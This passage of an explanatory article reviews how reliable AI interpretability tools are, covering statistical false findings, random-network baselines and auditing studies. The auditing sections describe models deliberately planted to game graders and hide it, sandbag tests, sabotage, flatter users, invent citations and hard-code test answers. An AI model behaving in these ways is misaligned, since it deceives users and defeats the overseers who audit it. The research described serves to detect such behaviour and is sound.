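| 5% threshold, repeated on a fresh sample | 12.5 | 83% |

The Bonferroni correction removes nearly all the false findings but misses most real effects of this size. Retesting on a fresh sample detects most of these effects but needs twice the data and lets about 12 false findings through. If Alice retests only her one neuron, a false finding has a 5% chance of passing.

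The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the share of false findings among the flagged cells. With a limit of 5%, if 50 of the 5,000 cells have p-values below 0.0005, it keeps all 50, because chance alone would produce about 2.5 such cells, which is 5% of 50.

None of these methods tests Alice's claim that the neuron may have predictive power. To test it, she would have to switch the neuron off and measure the model's rankings again.

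### What people report after 15 minutes

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues measured how often people report false findings when they explore data visually (*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, 2018). The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew which patterns were real. The experiment is also a chapter of Zgraggen's doctoral thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018).

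The 28 participants were all students who had taken a statistics course. Each received a different dataset of 300 or 1,000 records about either customers of a shopping website or people's sleep. Each column had a real relationship with only one other column, so only 6 of the 66 possible pairs among the 12 columns of shopping data were related. Participants had up to 15 minutes to explore the data with linked, filterable charts and write down any reliable observations.

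Participants reported 155 observations, and on average only 37.5% of a participant's observations were correct. Nearly all the errors were false patterns. The published averages imply that 91 of the 119 patterns participants reported were not real, while only one of their 36 statements that there was no pattern was wrong. Participants who rated their statistical knowledge more highly were not significantly more accurate.

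The researchers then watched the recordings with each participant, using eye-tracking data to work out what the person had been comparing. They found another 620 comparisons, about 22 per person, that participants had made but not reported. Finally, they turned the observations into statistical tests and checked them in different ways.

| How the patterns were checked | Average share of false patterns |
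|---|---|
| Participants' own judgement | 74% |
| Same data, correcting only for reported observations | 11% |
| Same data, correcting for unreported comparisons too | 5–6% |
| New data | 5–6% |

The 74% rate does not carry over to other tools. Zgraggen warns that it may vary greatly with the users, the charts and the data, and an engineer who knows a model well may do better. The gap between 11% and 5–6% is more general because it comes from ignoring the comparisons that produced no finding, and people who explore a matrix rarely remember all of those.

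One participant wrongly concluded that people who fall asleep faster sleep better, and spent the rest of the session looking for factors that affect how long it takes to fall asleep. In another case, a participant correctly noticed that a small majority of women slept longer than men, but none of the statistical tests detected it.

### Film reviews in an untrained network

The apparent brain activity in the dead salmon was a multiple-comparisons error. The researchers tested a very large number of small brain regions, and a few appeared to respond to photographs of people. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the error with BERT, the language model in which Bolukbasi and colleagues found neurons with several apparent meanings. The version used in the paper had random weights, so it had learned nothing about language.

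The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. In each layer, they calculated the main directions in which the activations varied, then checked whether a sentence's position along each direction correlated with whether the review was positive. Many combinations of layer and direction had p-values below 5%. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for the number of tests, and they expect that doing so would remove these weak correlations.

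Their other result would survive a correction. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, and it predicted the sentiment of reviews better than chance from the random network. Words carry information about sentiment, and some of it survives random processing. In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies. Someone who compared the trained network only with guessing would have concluded that training had taught BERT to represent sentiment, which this test doesn't support.

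Some findings held up in the comparison with random copies. The middle layers of BERT did better than its random copies on a test of grammatical categories such as noun and verb. Another language model, Pythia, represented the locations of places better than its random copies did by the final layers.

### Four ways to be wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four types of failure:

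- **Estimation error** comes from limited data and from chance, including uncorrected multiple comparisons.
- **Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim** occurs when, for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment from a network and concludes that the network computes it.

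The correlations in the random BERT come from both estimation error and a mismatch. More data and corrections reduce estimation error, and comparing with random networks catches many mismatches.

The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem because even unlimited data of the same kind cannot solve it. An appendix gives a minimal example. A network has one input, 0 or 1, and two units, A and B, that both copy the input. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher sets B to 0, the output is still correct, so the explanation that A carries the input to the output fits every input. The explanation that B carries it fits just as well and is equally simple, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't help researchers choose between them.

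Changing the units' values directly can separate these explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but the explanation that B alone determines the output predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that A alone determines it in the same way, so only the explanation that includes both units survives. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which changes will separate the competing explanations, and there can be many of them. Méloux and colleagues found thousands for one small XOR network.

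Non-identifiability also helps to explain why methods disagree. If many explanations fit the original data, a small change in the method can lead to a different one, and those explanations can make different predictions for new inputs. Estimation error is the more urgent problem for someone like Alice, though, because she needs to know whether her neuron's preference is real before she can ask which explanation accounts for it.

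### Heatmaps that ignore the model

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several ways of making these maps on Inception v3, an image classifier. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output, until the whole network was random. A map that explains what the network has learned should change completely.

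The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Maps that show only the gradient (how sensitive the output is to each pixel) and maps from GradCAM, a related method, did change.

With integrated gradients, one of the methods in Captum, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the attributions, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, almost immediately stopped matching the original ones. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit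 on a black background stays visible in the map of any network. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for an explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that these results depend partly on the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map should highlight it. A random network's map might highlight it too, and the two maps would then match even if the method worked.

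They therefore built tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the answer. Guided Backpropagation and the ordinary gradient highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

This is a good defence of Guided Backpropagation against the claim that it always ignores the model. But it doesn't justify the maps that stayed the same, because a map that looks identical for a random network can't show what training changed. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but suspect it is too easy to pass to help people choose between methods.

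### Learned features without learning

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a similar test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from copies of those models with random weights. An AI model labeled 100 learned features per autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated the feature.

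In the largest model, the labels for the trained and random versions scored about equally well. As a control, the researchers replaced each word's list of numbers with new random numbers every time the word appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

The control suggests why the random models did so well. An ordinary random model always receives the same word as the same list of numbers, so its activations still carry information about the word. An autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and a label that names the word will be accurate. The feature is a real pattern in the activations, but it isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

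Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores missed. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few. The researchers do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

The gap between trained and random models was larger for small Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found a clear gap in one-layer transformers and in models that play chess. A user who finds an accurate label on a Neuronpedia feature page can conclude that the feature responds to the thing named, but not that the model learned the concept in training.

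In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but stopped parts of the autoencoder from learning. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions could move only within about 37 degrees of where they started. In a third, the weights that determine what activates each feature stayed random.

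These restricted autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for the quality of feature labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for how well individual features matched known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for precise edits to the model's behaviour. An allowance of 37 degrees leaves room for a lot of learning, so not all of them were close to random. Still, the scores give little evidence that full training found better features.

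### Exploration proposes, a test disposes

Defenders of exploration can accept all these results, because they don't expect exploration to prove anything. The statistician John Tukey, who popularised exploratory data analysis in the 1960s, compared it to detective work, in which the detective develops hunches and a jury decides whether the evidence is good enough. *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference* (Hullman and Gelman, 2021) also describes Tukey as advocating that patterns be treated as provisional until they have been tested on different data.

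Exploration can be useful even when many of its findings are false. Zgraggen's participants found 28 real patterns and 91 false ones, and tests on new data removed most of the false ones. An unguided search would have to cover far more possibilities, and a person might not think of the right one without seeing something unexpected. Strict corrections during exploration would also discard weak but real effects, such as the difference in sleep between men and women.

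Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticize visualization in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, but they defend intuition on similar terms. They encourage researchers to use it as a starting point for clear hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. The visual tool doesn't have to provide the test. Lindsey and colleagues followed this pattern in their work on the Dallas prompt, naming the groups of features before they saw the results of their interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise doesn't apply its demands to work that only generates hypotheses.

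Hullman and Gelman think the division between exploratory and confirmatory analysis is too sharp. People who find a chart surprising must already have some expectation about the data. That expectation acts as a rough model, and looking at the chart informally tests it. They want tools to make these expectations explicit so that users can compare the data with them. VanderPlas (2021), in *Designing Graphics Requires Useful Experimental Testing Frameworks*, objects that their proposal is difficult to test or falsify.

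### When the defence fails

The defence depends on the second step, testing, which often doesn't happen. Hullman and Gelman cite several studies suggesting that visual tools encourage people to draw conclusions without testing them. In *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, Pu and Kay (2018) recall that Tukey called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed. Carol's ActiVis session, for example, ended with a hypothesis that Kahng and colleagues do not report testing.

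Testing a finding on the same data that suggested it is not much of a safeguard. Zgraggen gives the example of a charity that examines ten years of donations and sees that donors were unusually loyal in the year they received a USB drive. The data is random, but a test of that year alone gives a p-value of 0.028, which seems to confirm the finding. After a correction for all ten years, the p-value is about 0.3.

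Reusing a test set causes a similar problem. Suppose Alice follows up her hunch about unnecessary neurons by training 20 smaller models, each of which would answer 90% of questions correctly in the long run. She tests them all on the same 1,000 questions. Chance moves each score by about one percentage point, so if the models make unrelated errors, the best one will score nearly 92%. Alice would think she had found an improvement, but on new questions that model would probably score about 90%.

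A hypothesis can also be too vague to be proven wrong. "This neuron has something to do with location" fits almost any set of top examples that mention a place, whereas "This neuron responds more to questions about cities than to questions about people" could turn out to be wrong. Even a precise prediction can come true for the wrong reason if rival explanations predict the same result.

### Safeguards a tool could build in

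A tool could display a randomised version of the model next to the real one, so that users of a feature browser or saliency map could see at once whether a pattern also appears without training. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, some versions of this comparison take no more compute than running the model once. The right random version depends on the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered, while keeping the original word embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers added anything.

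For a matrix like the one in ActiVis, shuffling would be even simpler. ActiVis already multiplies a table of subset membership by a table of activations. The tool could randomly reassign the rows of the membership table to different instances, repeat the multiplication, and record the highest cell, after putting all cells on a common scale. If it does this $B$ times, the p-value for the highest cell in the real matrix is

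$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with an equal or higher maximum}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 shuffles produces a cell as high as the real one, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%. Because every shuffle searches the whole matrix, this method corrects for all 5,000 comparisons, even if the subsets overlap.

Held-out data would help protect users who define new subsets as they go from false findings. The tool could calculate the matrix from half of the instances and reveal the other half only after the user has written down a specific claim. With millions of instances, splitting the data would reduce precision only slightly. The tool would also have to count how often the user checks the held-out half, because repeated checks would eventually produce false findings there too.

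Zgraggen's thesis describes a working version of such a counter in Vizdom, a data analysis program. A "risk gauge" lists every hypothesis the user has tested and shows how much of their allowance for false discoveries remains. For each hypothesis, it also estimates how much more data would make the result significant. The program infers the user's hypotheses from the charts they create, but these inferences can easily be wrong, since someone looking at two bar charts might be comparing their averages, shapes or spread. In a preliminary experiment, a simple classifier used people's spoken words to identify which of five types of claim they were making, and was right 68% of the time.

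Showing uncertainty on the chart itself is less intrusive. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and insights*, found that this can improve people's decisions and lead to fewer false discoveries than making no correction.

Designers also have to decide when to warn the user. A warning at the end of a session doesn't interrupt the user's thinking. But the participant who believed that falling asleep quickly improves sleep spent the remaining time on a relationship that didn't exist, and an immediate warning could have prevented that.

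## How often do the tools find a known answer?

Comparing a model with random networks or shuffled data can show that a pattern isn't just chance, but it can't show that someone has explained the model correctly. Usually nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers train a model to make a particular mistake or follow a hidden rule. They then give the model to someone who doesn't know what they planted and count how often that person finds it. A plausible explanation that identifies the wrong rule counts as a failure, even if it fits what the tool displays.

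The count means little without a comparison, because people might find the answer without the tool. If a model describes its hidden rule when asked, a person with a feature browser may find the rule just by chatting with the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the "elicitation confounder" in *Pando*. A fair test needs a second group that works on the same model without the tool.

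An odd habit planted in a model through intensive training may also be easier to find than a fault that developed during ordinary training, because the intensive training may leave obvious traces. It may instead be harder to find if that training damaged the model.

### Smiley faces, forks and 1,000 people

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in ResNet50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four faults respond to a small picture pasted into the photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network label almost any photograph "bullfrog". Four respond to a change of style. Redrawing the whole photograph in the texture of elephant skin, for example, produces the label "ice cream". The other four respond to ordinary objects. For example, the network often labels a photograph containing a fork as a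 cicada. These last four are the most realistic, because image classifiers also learn associations with objects like forks in ordinary training.

Nine methods then generated pictures meant to reveal what triggers each wrong answer. Some of the methods were versions of feature visualization, and others came from research on fooling classifiers. For each method, 100 people looked at its pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods.

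On average, no single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The kind of feature visualization that Chris Olah and colleagues introduced in 2017 was among the least useful. A version that builds the image differently was among the best, but only when it visualized the output unit for the wrong answer. Visualizing the inner units that contributed most to that output worked less well. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through several units together, and that pictures of single units add a lot of irrelevant detail. No method reliably revealed the style triggers. People who saw all the pictures did best, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

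The researchers also tested 16 of Captum's attribution methods on an easier task, highlighting a trigger that was already pasted into the image. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

The survey was easier than real debugging because it gave participants a list of eight possible causes and the planted associations were unusually strong. But participants couldn't test their guesses, whereas an engineer who suspected forks could paste one into a few photographs and see how the model responded. The scores therefore measure how much participants could learn from the pictures alone.

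### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained the model to seek high scores from the automatic graders used in its training, and to conceal that aim. Four teams that knew nothing about this then investigated the model, and three discovered the aim.

Sparse autoencoders contributed to this success. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. Teams also used other techniques, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out things the model has learned not to say as an assistant. The result shows that people can find a concealed aim, but with four teams and several techniques, it doesn't show how much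 each tool helped.

Success can depend on the kind of access investigators have. Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran a later game in which investigators who could see only the models' outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Each team can play such a game only once, because it then knows the answer. Researchers have therefore replaced people with AI agents, which are language models that choose a tool, read the result and decide what to try next. According to Anthropic's 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one of its agents uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel.

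In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues gave agents the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. Agents with a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text, found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents without one. They could find it without seeing the data that had caused the behaviour, which earlier agents had needed to see.

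A good test includes harmless models, because an investigator who suspects every model will find all the bad ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. Tossing a coin for each model would give a perfect score only about 3% of the time. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

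### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include inventing citations when users ask for sources on AI safety, flattering every user, and subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit to it. This gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

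The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers compared 13 set-ups, running each 16 times per model.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
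|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's message, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
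| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. One of them, text completion, has the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. Results improved because the second AI model supplied many varied prompts and ran them all.

Five tools read or altered the model's internals. One used a sparse autoencoder. Another was the logit lens, which takes activations from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into scores for the next word. This shows which words the model scores highest partway through its calculation. A third was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two steered the model by adding a direction to its activations as it generated text.

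On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger concealment training, agents with these tools did slightly worse than agents that could only chat. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little with any type of model.

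Prompting was better even where the internal tools helped. Text completion reached 86.6% on the group of models for which the internal tools averaged 46.9%, probably because these models had learned their behaviour from documents. The same was true for a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Agents identified its habit in 1 of 16 runs with only chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two prompting tools. The agents that succeeded with the sparse autoencoder had seen features related to AI governance and criticism of government.

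### The tool-to-agent gap

The output of some tools contained good evidence of the planted behaviour, but agents with those tools did no better. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and suggest three causes.

Agents often failed to use a tool properly, or at all. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use text completion without a second model's help, it never did. When it could set the first words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

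Tools also distracted agents. Agents given summaries of automated test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, but found another, a strong concern for animal welfare, in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating them.

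Finally, agents saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, yet agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Other agents read summaries that described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and mistook this for flattery. One data scientist in the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues made a similar mistake with the income spike at age 38.

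A more capable agent might close some of this gap, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less help with the tools.

### Rules for buying a car

The Pando benchmark is a more controlled test because it separates what a tool adds from what the model's own explanations reveal. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each case listed ten details, but a hidden rule used only one to four of them. Some copies were trained to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and some were not trained to explain it. A separate AI system received ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted the model's other decisions.

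| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

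If the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, only gradient-based methods gave a consistent advantage. Relevance patching is a refined version of these methods. The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve on these results, and it gained only one or two percentage points.

The researchers also worked out why the other tools failed. They used each tool's output to score the importance of each detail, then checked what the scores depended on. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation in scores came from which detail it was (colour, for example), and only another 2% came from whether the rule used that detail. For relevance patching, these figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens can show that the model has registered a car's colour, but it shows hardly anything about whether colour affects the decision.

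These models are small and their rules are artificial. The AI system also received the circuit tracer's raw output, whereas researchers normally group the features and test them by intervention. The result may therefore understate what skilled researchers can do with circuit tracing.

### How the planting affects the result

A tool's success also depends heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues trained small language models to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely between methods, but no method made the habit consistently easier to find across all three habits and the different models.

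Habits were often hardest to find in the most realistic models, where the researchers worked the habit into part of the original training instead of adding it afterwards. Activation oracles and steering generally did worst or second worst on these models. Habits were also hard to find in models that had acquired them by imitating another model's replies. Activation oracles led to the right habit 16.3% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly. One possible reason is that the special training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves traces that the imitators don't pick up.

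The best results also generally required comparing the altered model with the original, but an engineer looking for a natural fault often has no fault-free version to compare against.

Planting can also damage a model, which makes it harder to read. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models that expressed the false beliefs about cakes equally often. One of them kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation, and the logit lens showed words related to the beliefs less often in that model than in the healthy one. Across 19 models with planted habits, the correlation between the models' general knowledge and the logit lens's success was 0.76.

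Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method. The original versions had scored only 85.7% as high in conversation as the model they came from. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Its poor results in Pando may therefore be partly due to damaged models, although this evidence is only a correlation.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

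Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, got known answers without planting anything. They looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the cause.

Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, misread a short program with a function called randomNum, which takes two inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that the function returns numbers from 2 to 9 for the inputs 10 and 2, but the true range is 2 to 11. The names had misled the model, which made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

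The researchers turned experiments like this into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would greatly change how often the behaviour occurred. Claude Opus 4.8 answered them after reading the conversation, sometimes with the help of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, adding a tool changed AUROC (here, the probability of rating a true claim above a false one) by between −0.012 and +0.004 across the settings they tried. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

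The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims. A planted habit is easier to spot because the tool only has to show something out of place, such as submarines in a conversation about something else. In the randomNum example, the cause was already in the prompt, and the hard part was working out which part of the prompt mattered.

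Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor change the prompt or the activations, because that would have meant running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result therefore applies to reading a model's internals, not to the interventions that circuit tracers also allow. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, cites the result and calls it an open challenge to find tools that give agents exceptional gains.

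### Agents that explain circuits

Agents can also interpret models themselves. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They used 84 small transformers built from short programs, so they knew what each important part does. The agent received those parts without their descriptions. It observed each one, proposed a hypothesis, tested it by intervention and tried again if the test failed.

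The best agents put 79% of the parts into the right one of five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. They correctly described the whole network's task in 83% of cases. Written descriptions of individual parts were less accurate, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The networks were very simple, with an average of two parts to explain.

The stronger agents usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed, and most failures came when they tested those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a test on Llama 3 8B, a naturally trained model, Claude correctly explained 8 of the 10 parts involved in adding three numbers. Unlike these agents, people who use visual tools often don't test their ideas at all.

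Agents can also appear to discover something they already know. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to explain circuits from six published studies, and its answers seemed competitive with human experts' answers. But the agent's underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised the published answer for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanations in a single step, did about as well as the agent, which used its tools an average of 14 times per part.

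Some of the experts' answers were doubtful too. One study had described an attention head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

Agents, like people, can be misled when they search many options for the best one. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent labeled a learned feature, tested the label on new sentences, and revised it up to four times. In one case, it changed the label from technology and troubleshooting to informal French.

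One of the four revised labels scored higher than the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the AI model. But if all five labels were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, a revised label would still score highest 80% of the time. The scores also came from the agent's own tests, not from known answers. Comparing the original with only the final revision, using new sentences, could show whether the revisions helped.

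### Discoveries in real models

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that interpretability tools had found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. In one of the best-documented cases since then, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language.

Anthropic's researchers read the natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the activations, which suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. One prompt that the model answered in Russian mentioned vodka, but it still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English whose replies were still in the original language. This is strong evidence because the faulty data exists whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

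It is less clear that the researchers needed the tool. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each for its five best explanations. Opus 4.1 included faulty data of this kind among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The tool may still have saved time by pointing to one explanation, whereas someone would have to check each of the models' guesses.

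The autoencoder's descriptions also contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often get the general theme right but details wrong, such as naming a king who doesn't appear in a text about his dynasty. The built-in check, in which a second model turns the description back into activations, doesn't guarantee that a description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment with Qwen2.5 7B in which the researchers started an autoencoder off with implausible statements. It rebuilt the activations nearly as accurately as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

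Interventions provide a better check. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned it back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

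Researchers have also made verified discoveries by exploring models from the outside. Karvonen and colleagues edited prompts to find thousands of explanations for natural behaviour, at about one to two dollars each. One model kept replacing a user's data with a sine wave when it converted code to MATLAB, a programming language for engineers. The agent testing the model found the same behaviour with other MATLAB prompts, but never when it asked for R or JavaScript.
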